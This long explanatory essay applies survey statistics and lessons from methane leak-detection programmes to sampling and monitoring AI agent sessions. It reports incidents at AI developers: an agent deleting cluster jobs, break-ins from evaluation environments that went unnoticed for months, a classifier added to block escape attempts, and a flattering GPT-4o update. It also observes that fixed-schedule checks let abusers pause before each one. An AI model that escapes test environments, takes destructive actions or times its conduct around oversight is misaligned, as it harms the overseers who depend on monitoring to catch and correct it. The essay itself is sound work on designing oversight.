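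Random review can pay for itself when a failure has a lasting cause. Suppose a bug does $10 of damage in one session in 1,000, or $100,000 a day in total, until someone fixes it. Random review has a 95% chance of revealing the bug within three days, and each day sooner that it gets the bug fixed saves five times the daily monitoring budget. But a bug that appears in one session in a million takes 1,000 days on average to show up in the sample, and by then it may have done most of its damage.

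OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Both include monitoring, and the company can use the same transcripts to catch misalignment and to measure it if the company knows each transcript's chance of being selected.

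### How much AI developers examine

Published figures come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI and mostly concern agents that work inside those companies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a company document, lists how much internal traffic two automated monitors examine after the fact.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
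| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anthropic examines some kinds of traffic far more heavily than others, so the traffic it examines is not a uniform sample of all traffic. It presumably selects at random within each kind.

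The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic examined at 0.2%. If that rate applied to whole runs, the monitor would have a 2% chance of examining at least one of ten harmful runs. The rate probably applies to single exchanges with the model, which makes long runs easier to catch. In a run of 500 exchanges, the monitor would have a 63% chance of examining at least one exchange. If the harm were visible in only 20 of them, the monitor would have a 4% chance of examining at least one of those. A published sampling rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to runs or exchanges.

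A sample also can't include activity that is missing from the records. The same summary describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic had not logged AI use by the employee involved, so sampling at any rate in the table would have missed the incident. People discovered what the agent was doing only because of the deletions.

Both companies have moved towards examining everything automatically. OpenAI has said that its monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding-agent traffic, and that the rest comes mainly from custom or local setups. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. It later acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. According to a letter to the company from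 Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, one break-in from April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began going through its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August it found another break-in, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed.

Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most internal use of agents by its frontier models. Its internal cybersecurity evaluations now also include a classifier that can block an attempt to escape the test environment before it happens.

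A company can also check all its traffic afterward. For 11 months until April 2026, a faulty setting switched off Anthropic's filters against biological misuse for outside contractors and stopped the system from recording flags. The contractors' traffic in that period came to about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later had a model check every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62. A random sample of 0.02% of the transcripts would have had about a 1% chance of including any of those 62.

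Random sampling is still useful when an automated monitor examines every session, because someone has to read sessions that the monitor passed as harmless. OpenAI says its checks on its monitoring system include audits of current internal traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

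## Giving riskier sessions a higher chance of review

Before anyone reads a session, the imaginary provider knows which product it came from, which tools the model could use and how long it ran. A uniform sample ignores this information. The provider could instead give sessions where agents handle payments a much higher chance of review than ordinary chats, then correct its estimates for the difference in review rates.

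### Correcting for unequal chances

To make the correction, the provider weights each reviewed session by the inverse of its chance of review. A session with a 1 in 300 chance counts as 300 sessions, and one with a 1 in 30,000 chance counts as 30,000. If π_i is the chance that session i enters the sample and y_i is the harm in it, then

estimated total harm = sum of y_i / π_i over the reviewed sessions

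Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. It is unbiased because each session adds y_i/π_i to the estimate with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds y_i. The estimate therefore averages out to the true total, whatever chances of review the provider chose.

The proof fails if any session has no chance of review, because that session's harm never enters the estimate. *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, an article in Statistics Canada's journal, notes that such a design rules out unbiased estimates of totals.

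Unbiased estimates are right on average, but each one can still be too far off to be useful. *Basu's elephants* (Sheen, 2024) recounts an example from Debabrata Basu. A circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants but can weigh only one, and plans to weigh an average-sized elephant and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw that gives that elephant a 99% chance of being picked and each of the others a 1 in 4,900 chance. The weighted estimate for the herd is then unbiased, but it is about the weight of one elephant if the draw picks the average-sized one, and 4,900 times the chosen animal's weight if it picks any other.

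The statistician's mistake was to choose chances unrelated to weight. If each elephant's chance had been proportional to its weight, any draw would have given exactly the right total. A provider can't make each session's chance of review exactly proportional to its harm, because it doesn't know the harm in advance, but it can get closer than a uniform sample does.

### How many reviews each stratum should get

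Stratified sampling, which samples each stratum at its own rate, is the simplest way to vary the chances. For stratum h, let

- N_h be the number of sessions,
- S_h be the standard deviation of harm per session within the stratum,
- c_h be the cost of one review, and
- n_h be the number of reviews.

If the provider reviews only a small part of each stratum, the variance of the estimated total is the sum of N_h²S_h²/n_h over the strata. One more review in stratum h lowers the variance by about N_h²S_h²/n_h² and costs c_h. If a dollar reduced the variance more in one stratum than in another, the provider should move money there. At the best split, a dollar therefore achieves the same reduction everywhere, which requires

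n_h ∝ N_h × S_h / √c_h

With equal costs, this is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Cochran (1977) proves the version with unequal costs in *Sampling Techniques*, and SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* documents a standard software implementation. A stratum gets more reviews if it is large, if harm varies a lot within it, or if its reviews cost less.

Cochran illustrates the gain with the 1930 populations of 64 large American cities, which totaled 19.6 million. Estimating that total from a simple random sample of 24 cities gives a standard error of 2.4 million. If the 16 largest cities form one stratum and the other 48 a second, sampling both at the same rate reduces the error to 1.4 million. Taking 12 cities from each stratum reduces it to 1.0 million. Neyman's formula gives almost exactly that equal split, because there are a third as many big cities but their populations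 vary about three times as much.

### Measuring severe failures and catching them

Suppose the imaginary provider divides its traffic into three strata: privileged agents (which can move money or change other people's systems), coding sessions and chats. Suppose also that it knows what share of severe failures occurs in each stratum. The table includes only these failures, which cost $100 million each.

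| Stratum | Sessions a day (N) | Share of severe failures | S | N × S | Best split for measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged agents | 100,000 | 90% | $30,000 | $3.0 billion | 340 |
| Coding | 900,000 | 9% | $3,160 | $2.8 billion | 320 |
| Chats | 9,000,000 | 1% | $333 | $3.0 billion | 340 |

For a rare failure of fixed size, S is the harm times the square root of the failure's probability. A privileged-agent session has a 9 in 100 million chance of a severe failure, which would cause $100 million of harm. The square root of that probability is 0.0003, so S is $30,000.

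Chats get as many reviews as privileged-agent sessions, even though they contain only 1% of the severe failures. A privileged-agent session is 8,100 times as likely as a chat to contain a severe failure, but it is only 90 times as likely to be reviewed, because the chance of review rises with the square root of the chance of failure. If the provider reviewed very few chats, a failure found in one would get so much weight that it would distort the estimate.

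Proportional sampling, which reviews every stratum at the same rate, would assign 10 reviews to privileged agents, 90 to coding and 900 to chats. The best split cuts the variance to about a thirteenth of that level, which lowers the standard error from $1 billion to about $280 million. But the expected severe harm is only $1 million a day, so an estimate of zero every day would usually be closer to the truth. Reducing the standard error to half of the expected harm would take about 313 million reviews, or 860 years at 1,000 a day.

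If the provider wants to catch severe failures instead, all 1,000 reviews should go to privileged agents. Each review of a privileged-agent session has the same small chance of finding a severe failure, which is 90 times the chance for a coding session and 8,100 times the chance for a chat. The provider should therefore review other strata only after reviewing all 100,000 privileged-agent sessions, which would cost $2 million a day.

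The provider would then find one severe failure about every 11,000 days, compared with one every million days under uniform sampling. The measurement split would find one about every 32,000 days, because it assigns two-thirds of the reviews to strata that contain a tenth of the severe failures. A provider aiming to catch severe failures would assign no reviews to those strata, so the right split depends on the aim.

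Dividing the traffic into strata is not enough for either purpose. Even at its best, stratification leaves the provider waiting 30 years to catch one failure. A privileged-agent session carries an expected $9 of severe harm and costs $20 to review, so the review would cost more than it saved even if the reviewer could undo all the damage. The provider needs a way to tell which sessions within a stratum are more dangerous.

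### Costs and unknown variances

The square root in Neyman's formula also limits the effect of cost. Privileged agents may do long runs that take more work to read. If each of their reviews cost $80 and the others still cost $20, the best split of the $20,000 for measurement would be about 127 reviews for privileged agents and 240 and 253 for the other two groups. Privileged agents would get fewer reviews than before but about half of the money. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) derives a similar rule for database queries, where drawing a random record costs more in some strata than in others.

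Nobody knows S in advance, which is a harder problem. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring classifiers, because estimating the variance in each stratum would itself take many labelled cases. They instead sample from each stratum in proportion to its size.

The provider could also learn the variances as results arrive. *TS-Neyman* (2026) does this by updating the allocation with Thompson sampling, which draws plausible values based on what is known so far and acts on them. This suits outcomes that show up in a modest sample. For severe failures, the first reviews in every stratum would almost certainly find none, so for years the allocation would depend on the provider's initial guess.

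### Giving each session its own chance

Importance sampling extends the idea from strata to individual sessions. The provider gives each session a risk score, gives sessions with higher scores a higher chance of review, and weights each reviewed session by the inverse of that chance. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the ideal version, in which each item's chance is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance. If failures are rare and all the same size, a session that is 100 times as likely to fail should therefore have about ten times the chance of review.

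Marsigli and Lopez de Haro divided labels among strata in proportion to their size, then used scores to choose which cases to label within each stratum. The scores usually measured how unsure the classifier was. They tested the method on six data sets for which they already had the right answers, so they could repeat each design hundreds of times and measure its error.

The table shows efficiency relative to plain random sampling. A value of 2 means half the mean squared error, or roughly the accuracy of a random sample twice as large.

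| Task | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast tumours | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
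| Credit card defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

For the industrial classifier, 500 labels chosen using both scores and strata were about as informative as 3,160 random ones. The scores helped most where errors were rare, which is encouraging for AI monitoring. On the breast tumour data, scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling because they predicted the classifier's errors poorly, but adding strata made the results better than random sampling. On another set of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, scores alone did better than the combination, reaching 3.44 compared with 2.20.

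These are selected configurations from a larger grid, and a provider would have to choose its strata and scores before knowing which worked best. The study also counted errors without weighting them by harm. Its rarest errors were more than four million times as common as the imaginary provider's severe failures. A sixfold or even tenfold efficiency gain would help little with failures that rare, though it would help a great deal with minor ones.

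### Daily measurement at Pinterest

The image-sharing site Pinterest has run a system of this kind for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given rule. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

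views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, but it affects only which items are selected. A separate language model labels each item, and the estimate weights each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection. The constant keeps that chance above zero for every item. New items without a score get a stand-in score, such as the day's median, so they can still be selected.

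Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas listed in the paper. Compared with sampling by views alone, the scores multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. At these sample sizes, the company can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the rate from one week to the next. It can also use the same sample to estimate the rate by country or by part of the site, because the system records where each item's views came from.

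Finding ten times as many violations doesn't make an estimate ten times as precise. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules. With 10,000 draws, using the scores to set each item's chance of selection raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Narrowing it that much without the scores would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels.

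Weighting for unequal chances of review doesn't correct wrong labels. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the recorded violations are false. The imaginary provider's minor failures also occur at a rate of 0.1%. For severe failures among privileged agents, which are much rarer, a reviewer who raised one false alarm per million sessions would report 11 false cases for every real one.

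If the provider knows the labeller's catch rate r and false-flag rate f, it can correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

But estimating a tiny f accurately requires checking many harmless cases. So Pinterest sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers, and has experts check the most influential violations before it accepts a sudden jump as real.

Facebook, YouTube and Snap were the only platforms known to publish similar measurements, according to *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023). In its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), Meta explains that it uses stratified or random samples of views and has at least two people review each one. For the last quarter of 2021, it estimated that 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook were of hate speech. For rarer content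 such as terrorist propaganda, it gave only an upper bound, "at most 0.05%". By the rule of three, about 6,000 random views without a violation would support such a bound.

### What badly calibrated scores do

Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 10% of sessions with a score of 10% contain a failure. Badly calibrated scores don't bias a weighted estimate as long as every session has some chance of review, but they can make it much noisier. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy or produce an infinite variance.

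Overconfident scores are especially damaging. Suppose a screen flags 100,000 of the imaginary provider's 10 million sessions, and these contain 9,000 of the day's 10,000 minor failures. If the provider spent 90% of its reviews on the flagged sessions to match their share of the failures, the estimate would have a standard error of about 10,000 failures, the same as under uniform sampling. Reviewers would read only 100 of the 9.9 million unflagged sessions, so each failure they found there would count as 99,000.

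Reviewing about 220 flagged sessions and 780 unflagged ones would give the most precise measurement, with a standard error of about 4,050. Using 90% of the reviews on flagged sessions would be best only if the screen missed about one failure in 10,000.

Automatic judges of AI output can cause the same mistake. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that a judge gave one stratum nearly perfect scores. The scores implied that outcomes there hardly varied, so the allocation rule cut the stratum's human labels from 25 to five, although the stratum still contributed substantial uncertainty.

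In their simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, which exaggerated the differences between them. A fifth of the sampled items were then violations, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the original scores because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. The team also made the scores worse at separating violations from harmless content, as might happen when a scoring model goes out of date. The interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration, while bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

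A provider can limit the damage from wrong scores by drawing some of its sample uniformly. Hesterberg (1995) shows in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* that this caps the weights. If the imaginary provider drew 100 of its 1,000 reviews uniformly, every session would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of review, so no session could count as more than 100,000 sessions, however wrong its score.

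### Why no stratum should have a zero chance

In this example, the provider could estimate severe harm more precisely by not reviewing chats at all. Dividing the chat reviews between the other two strata would reduce the standard error from $280 million to $185 million, and the estimate would miss only $10,000 of expected harm a day. Precision alone therefore doesn't justify the rule that every session must have some chance of review.

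The better reason to review some chats is that the provider may be wrong about where the failures are. If half of the severe failures happened in chats instead of 1%, an estimate without chats would omit half of the expected harm, and the provider would never discover the mistake by reviewing only agents.

Reviewing a few chats doesn't guarantee that the provider will find severe failures there either. After a year of 340 reviews a day without finding one, the provider could conclude only that fewer than about 220 a day occur in chats. The reviews are more likely to reveal an unexpected fault that occurs more often. The provider also needs at least two reviews in every stratum to estimate the variance within it, as Cochran notes.

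### Why the provider has to cap harm

Neyman's formula requires a finite standard deviation, S, for every stratum, so it can't be used for a distribution with infinite variance, such as the Pareto curve that fits the methane data. Even if harm has an upper limit, any estimate of S will depend on the largest failure on record, so the provider would tend to divide its reviews according to where the last big accident happened.

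Inverse-probability weights don't solve this problem. They can keep the variance finite if a session's chance of review rises fast enough with the harm in it, but a risk score usually estimates whether a session contains a failure, not how much harm the failure will do. Two failures with the same score get the same weight, even if one does 10,000 times as much harm.

Capping the harm counted per session makes the variance finite and manageable. With a tail index of 1.3, a cap at 1,000 times the harm of the smallest failure excludes about 10% of the total harm. Raising the cap tenfold halves the excluded share but makes the variance about five times as large.

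The imaginary provider's harm is more concentrated than that. With harm capped at $1,000 a session, the true figure is about $110,000 a day, and a year of uniform reviews would estimate it with a standard error of about $17,000. Stratified or importance sampling could reduce that error, but the cap leaves out about 91% of the provider's expected harm.

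## How often to look, and with how sharp an instrument

The sampling designs above determine which sessions a provider reads, but the provider also has to decide how often to look for a fault and how much to spend on each look. Methane regulators face the same choice between a few careful visits and many quick ones, and US rules specify how many quick visits can replace a careful one.

### How long a lasting failure goes unfixed

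A lasting failure keeps doing harm until someone ends it, so the total harm depends on how long it lasts. Examples include a leaking valve and a model version that gives dangerous advice whenever users ask a certain question.

Suppose that inspections take place every T days and that each has a probability p of detecting the failure. A failure can start at any point between two inspections, so the next inspection comes T/2 days later on average. If every inspection has the same chance of success, whatever happened at earlier ones, detection takes 1/p inspections on average. That adds 1/p − 1 intervals after the first inspection. The response takes a further R days. In total,

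average time to fix = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + R = T(1/p − 1/2) + R

The table gives the average in days, leaving out R.

| Inspection interval | 90% chance of detection | 50% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (90 days) | 55 | 135 | 405 |
| Monthly (30 days) | 18 | 45 | 135 |
| Weekly | 4.3 | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| Daily | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

With a monthly check that detects half of the failures present, a failure goes undetected for an average of 45 days, compared with 55 days for a quarterly check that detects 90%. But if the repair then takes 60 days, the failure lasts 105 or 115 days in total, and the choice of check hardly matters.

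Repetition helps less when a check tends to miss the same failures each time. Suppose a monthly check has a 90% chance of detecting an obvious failure and a 10% chance of detecting a subtle one, and the two kinds are equally common. Obvious failures last 18 days on average and subtle ones 285, so the overall average is about 152 days. It would be 45 days if the check had a 50% chance of detecting each failure. A failure that the check can't detect lasts until something else reveals it.

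Some failures end by themselves before anyone inspects. If a failure lasts d days and d is shorter than T, the chance that an inspection falls within those days is d/T, so the chance of catching the failure is p × d/T. A monthly check would catch at most one in ten failures that last three days. When it catches one, on average half of the harm has already happened.

Regular checks are also predictable, so someone who abuses a model can pause just before each one. A provider could make this harder by checking at one random moment in each quarter. If each check has a 90% chance of detecting a lasting failure, this raises the average time to detect one only from 55 days to about 62. Four checks a year at completely random times would raise it to 100 days.

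To choose the interval, a provider can weigh the cost of checking against the harm it prevents. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the average number of new faults per day, and h the harm that each fault does per day. Leaving out harm during the response, the daily cost of checks and harm together is

c/T + λhT(1/p − 1/2)

and it is lowest when

T = √[c / (λh(1/p − 1/2))]

Suppose the imaginary provider can test its live model for $20,000, with a 90% chance of detecting a certain kind of fault. Such a fault appears every 100 days on average and does $100,000 of harm a day. The best interval between tests is just under six days, which brings the total cost of testing and harm to about $7,000 a day. Testing weekly would cost almost the same. The total would rise to $19,000 a day with monthly tests, mostly from harm, and to $20,600 with daily tests, mostly from testing. The best testing frequency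 increases with the square root of the harm, so a fault that does 100 times as much harm justifies testing only ten times as often.

### What repeated methane surveys achieved

Regulators usually want to know by what percentage surveys cut emissions. Ravikumar and Lyon (2018), in *Impact of survey frequency on emissions mitigation at oil and gas sites*, estimated this with FEAST, the leak simulator introduced earlier. They simulated eight years at a gas well site, using average emissions and survey costs from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Leak sizes came from field measurements, and the camera's chance of detection came from blind tests with controlled gas releases.

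In Lyon's simulation, annual surveys cut emissions by about 32% and semiannual surveys by about 54%. EPA had assumed 40% for annual surveys, 60% for semiannual surveys and 80% for quarterly surveys. Lyon worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group, but the simulated reductions were smaller than those EPA had assumed.

In the formula, halving T halves the time that a detectable leak lasts. In the simulation, doubling the number of surveys reduced the remaining emissions by only a third, from 68% of the original level to 46%. Leaks that the camera rarely detects could explain part of the difference, as could leaks that would have ended before the next survey anyway.

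The second survey was still good value. It raised the annual cost per site from $1,045 to $1,723 and, based on the percentages, prevented about 1.2 more short tons of methane. That is around $565 a ton, close to the average cost per ton with one survey.

How crews carry out a survey also matters. Ravikumar and Lyon note that the smallest leak a camera can detect may be almost a hundred times as large when the operator stands 50 feet away instead of 5. A rule that sets only the number of surveys could lose much of its effect if crews hurry.

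For *Repeated leak detection and repair surveys reduce methane emissions* (2020), Ravikumar, Roda-Stuart and colleagues surveyed 36 gas facilities in Alberta, all run by one company. The crew returned to eight of them 6 to 13 months later without warning the site managers. By then 93% of the original leaks had stopped, but new leaks had appeared, so emissions from leaks had fallen by only 22%, from 274 to 214 kg a day.

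Comparing one survey with the next may understate the benefit, since the next survey measures the leaks just before another round of repairs. The first repairs stopped about 90% of the leaking gas, which left roughly 27 kg a day. If emissions then climbed steadily to the 214 kg a day measured by then, they averaged about 121 kg a day, or 56% less than at the first survey. The true average depends on how quickly the company made its repairs, which the study didn't track.

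Total emissions at the eight sites fell by 44%, close to the 40% EPA had assumed for annual surveys, but this is weak evidence for EPA's figure. Most of the drop came from vents, which release gas by design, and the company had fixed only two of them. The number of tank level indicators releasing gas fell from 12 to one, and the estimated effect of that alone exceeded the entire net reduction. The team couldn't safely measure emissions from tanks, so it used averages from other studies. It also had no comparison group.

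A larger experiment in Alberta did have a control group. Wang, Barlow and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Controlled Experiment Demonstrates Effectiveness of Methane Leak Detection and Repair Programs*, divided 204 oil and gas sites into four groups. Crews surveyed three of the groups annually, twice a year or three times a year, and told the operators which parts were leaking. In the control group, they surveyed the sites at the beginning and end of the year but reported only safety hazards. The regulator had given the crews the right to enter, so the study didn't depend on companies volunteering.

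At the 26 sites where operators made repairs after every survey, the average number of leaks fell from 5.0 to 2.6 between 2018 and 2019. At control sites it fell from 2.3 to 2.0. The operators decided whether to make repairs, so this isn't the randomised comparison. The 26 sites also started with more than twice as many leaks as the control sites, and unusually high counts tend to fall by the next survey even without repairs.

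The results for the amount of gas are less favourable. Leak emissions fell by 57% at the control sites, about the same as the 55% across all sites together. Operators at the control sites had probably fixed a few large leaks during ordinary maintenance. The number of leaks above 100 kg a day at those sites fell from five to one, which accounted for 94% of the group's reduction. Because so much of the total depends on a handful of leaks, even an experiment of this size can't reliably measure how much gas the surveys saved.

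It also cannot show whether three surveys a year work better than one, because operators made repairs after every survey at only six of the roughly 45 sites surveyed twice a year and five of the roughly 45 surveyed three times.

The experiment is more informative about what happens to a leak between surveys. Unrepaired leaks at flanges and valves kept emitting at about the same rate, which fits the formula's assumption of constant harm per day. Repaired leaks seemed to stay fixed, but this is partly because of how Wang and colleagues classified them. They counted any tagged leak that had stopped as repaired, and they counted a leak as never repaired if a repair had failed and the operator hadn't written a date on the tag. Repairs may also be less reliable elsewhere. The Nelson Institute's *Edwards finds that repairs to natural gas distribution system don’t always work* describes a study of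 city gas pipelines in which some repairs failed.

### Trading sharpness for frequency

The 2024 US methane rule lets operators replace regular camera surveys with a faster screening method, such as aircraft flyovers, if they screen often enough. The less sensitive the instrument, the more often they have to screen. Sensitivity is measured by a detection threshold, the emission rate that the instrument detects 90% of the time. CustomsMobile's *Table 1 to Subpart OOOOb of Part 60* reproduces the official schedule for sites that would otherwise need quarterly camera surveys. J. J. Keller (2024) reproduces a looser one for sites that would otherwise need semiannual surveys. Both schedules appeared in the Federal Register on 8 March 2024.

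| Largest threshold allowed (kg an hour) | Sites otherwise on quarterly surveys | Sites otherwise on semiannual surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quarterly | Twice a year |
| 2 | Every two months | Three times a year |
| 5 | Monthly | Quarterly |
| 10, with a yearly camera survey | Every two months | Three times a year |
| 15, with a yearly camera survey | Monthly | Quarterly |
| 15, without a camera survey | Not allowed | Every two months |

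For sites on the stricter schedule, an operator who screens every two months can use an instrument one-fifth as sensitive if a crew also visits with a camera once a year. The yearly visit can catch leaks that the screening method can't detect, however often it is done. Even if the camera has a 90% chance of detecting such a leak on each visit, the leak lasts 223 days on average, but without the visits it could last for years.

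EPA has used the same principle for much smaller leaks. CustomsMobile's *Table 1 to Subpart A of Part 60* (2008) reproduces an older rule for finding leaking equipment. An operator who inspected every two months needed an instrument that could detect a leak of 60 grams an hour, but an operator who inspected monthly could use one that detected 100 grams an hour.

These exchange rates depend on how much gas comes from sources of each size. *The Role of Emission Size Distribution on the Efficacy of New Technologies* (2024) recalculated them using aircraft measurements, which include many more sources between 1 and 10 kg an hour than EPA's model did. With a detection threshold below 10 kg an hour, an operator could match the standard camera programme with fewer surveys than the rule requires. With a threshold of 30 kg an hour, no survey frequency could match it, because most sources in most US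 basins emit less than that.

Inspecting more often shortens only the leaks that the instrument can detect. Even continuous screening can't cut emissions by more than the share that comes from sources above the detection threshold. In a Pareto distribution with minimum source size m and tail index α, the share from sources larger than x is (m/x)^(α−1), so with a tail index of 1.3, raising the threshold tenfold halves that share. In ground-based estimates by Williams and colleagues, facilities emitting at least 25 kg an hour account for half of US emissions, so a threshold of 30 kg an hour would limit the reduction to less than half. EPA credited quarterly camera surveys with an 80% reduction. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes gas that equipment vents by design, but the gap is large.

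A less sensitive instrument can also become less useful as the large leaks disappear. In the Alberta experiment, leaks above 100 kg a day (about 4 kg an hour) produced 71% of leak emissions in 2018 but only 42% a year later. An operator who could detect only leaks of that size would have had much less to find in the second year.

The US requirements may change. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an October 2026 proposal to set separate standards for different types of well site, for example based on how much they produce. The public can comment until 16 December, according to EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*.

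### Lasting faults in AI

Some AI failures continue until someone stops them. A faulty model version keeps giving bad answers until the provider withdraws it, and an abusive account can do harm until someone closes it. The faulty setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-misuse filters for outside contractors lasted 11 months.

Inspecting a model for such a fault often means reading a batch of recent sessions, and a larger batch is more likely to reveal it. For the same money, the imaginary provider could read 1,000 random sessions every day or 7,000 once a week. The earlier bug affects one session in 1,000 and costs $100,000 a day. If reviewers recognise every case they read, they find the bug after 1.1 days on average with daily batches. A weekly batch is almost certain to include a case, but detection takes 3.5 days on average, so reading daily saves about $240,000 per fault.

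Splitting the same number of reviews into smaller batches doesn't help find a fault that affects only one session in a million. Such a fault takes about 1,000 days to find on either schedule. To find it sooner, the provider has to read more sessions or choose them better.

A provider could review more sessions by using a cheaper reviewer. Suppose a small model costs $1 per session and recognises 20% of the failures it reads, while a $20 review recognises 90%. The small model finds more than four times as many failures per dollar, so it should reveal a common fault sooner. But it may consistently misclassify some other fault as normal behaviour, and no number of cheap reviews will reveal that one. A provider could therefore combine frequent cheap checks with an occasional batch of close reviews, chosen independently of the cheap reviewer's results, as the US rule does.

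Providers should also expect new faults to replace the ones they fix. If a provider closed 93% of its abusive accounts, abuse might fall by much less, because the same people can open new accounts and other people can start abusing the service. The number of accounts closed is a poor measure of the harm prevented, as the share of leaks repaired was in Alberta.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent that deletes a firm's records and backups may do all its damage within a minute. If it does, d/T is close to zero, so periodic inspection has almost no chance of catching the failure in progress.

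To prevent harm from an irreversible action, a provider needs a check before the action takes effect, such as a classifier that can block it or a person who has to approve it. There is only one chance to catch the action, so the check's catch rate matters more than it does for a lasting fault. If a daily inspection's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, a lasting fault continues for 1.5 days on average instead of 0.6. If a blocking classifier's catch rate falls by the same amount, five times as many harmful actions get through. A provider can therefore accept a lower catch rate for lasting faults if it repeats the check often, but it needs a high one for irreversible actions.

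But irreversible actions often have lasting causes, and later inspection can still prevent a repetition. Suppose a flaw in the imaginary provider's agent software leads to a $100 million break-in every 100 days on average, and to a failed attempt every day. Reviewers who look for failed attempts could find the flaw before any attempt succeeds. If each quarterly check has a 90% chance of detecting the flaw, the flaw lasts 55 days on average and causes an expected $55 million of harm. With weekly checks of the same quality, the flaw lasts an average of 4.3 days and causes an expected $4.3 million of harm.

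The calculation holds only if failed attempts appear in the logs and reviewers recognise them. If a break-in is the first sign of the flaw, even a perfect review can prevent only later break-ins. Speed still matters then. Anthropic did not find one of its January break-ins until August, so the same cause could have led to others for about seven months.

### Checking after a change

Worn valves can start leaking on any day, so it makes sense to inspect them on a fixed schedule. Faults in AI systems often begin when a provider changes something, so checks can be timed to those changes. For example, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering reached users worldwide at once, and its starting date was known exactly.

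A provider that knows when a fault is likely to begin can avoid most of the wait for the next scheduled check. Suppose it checks quarterly and also one day after each release, and each check has an independent 90% chance of detecting a fault. A fault that begins with a release lasts one day if the extra check detects it. In the other 10% of cases, it lasts another 55 days on average. The overall average is 1 + 0.1 × 55, or 6.5 days, compared with 55 days for quarterly checks alone. If only 70% of faults begin with a release and the others start at random times, the average over all faults is about 21 days.

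The triggers should include new tools and permissions as well as new models, because a new tool or permission can turn a harmless mistake into an irreversible one even if the model hasn't changed. Changes to the monitoring system also need a check. After changing a filter's settings, a provider can send through a planted failure and see whether the filter blocks and records it. This test, run on the contractors' traffic, could have revealed Anthropic's faulty setting within a day.

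A single check on the day after a release will miss some faults. Few people may have used a new tool by then, and users may need weeks to discover a prompt that defeats a new model. The provider could check again three and ten days after the release, then return to its normal schedule. It still needs that schedule to catch faults that begin outside its control, such as those caused by a change to a website its agents use or by a new group of abusive users.

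Companies that change their systems every day can't do a close review after each change. They could run automatic tests after small changes, such as a new wording in the system prompt, and save close review for changes that let the model do more damage than before. For example, when an agent is first able to send payments, they should review a much larger share of its sessions than they did a month earlier.

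## What methane programmes show about screening first and inspecting later

Tiered screening saves an operator money only if it costs less than the camera inspections it avoids. Fox et al. simulated tiered programmes for oil and gas sites and calculated how much an operator could afford to spend on screening in each programme if it had to cut leaks as much as ordinary camera surveys do.

### The simulation

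In each tiered programme, the operator ranked the sites after a screening and sent a camera crew to the highest-ranked ones. The crew tagged each leak it found, and the operator repaired the tagged leaks.

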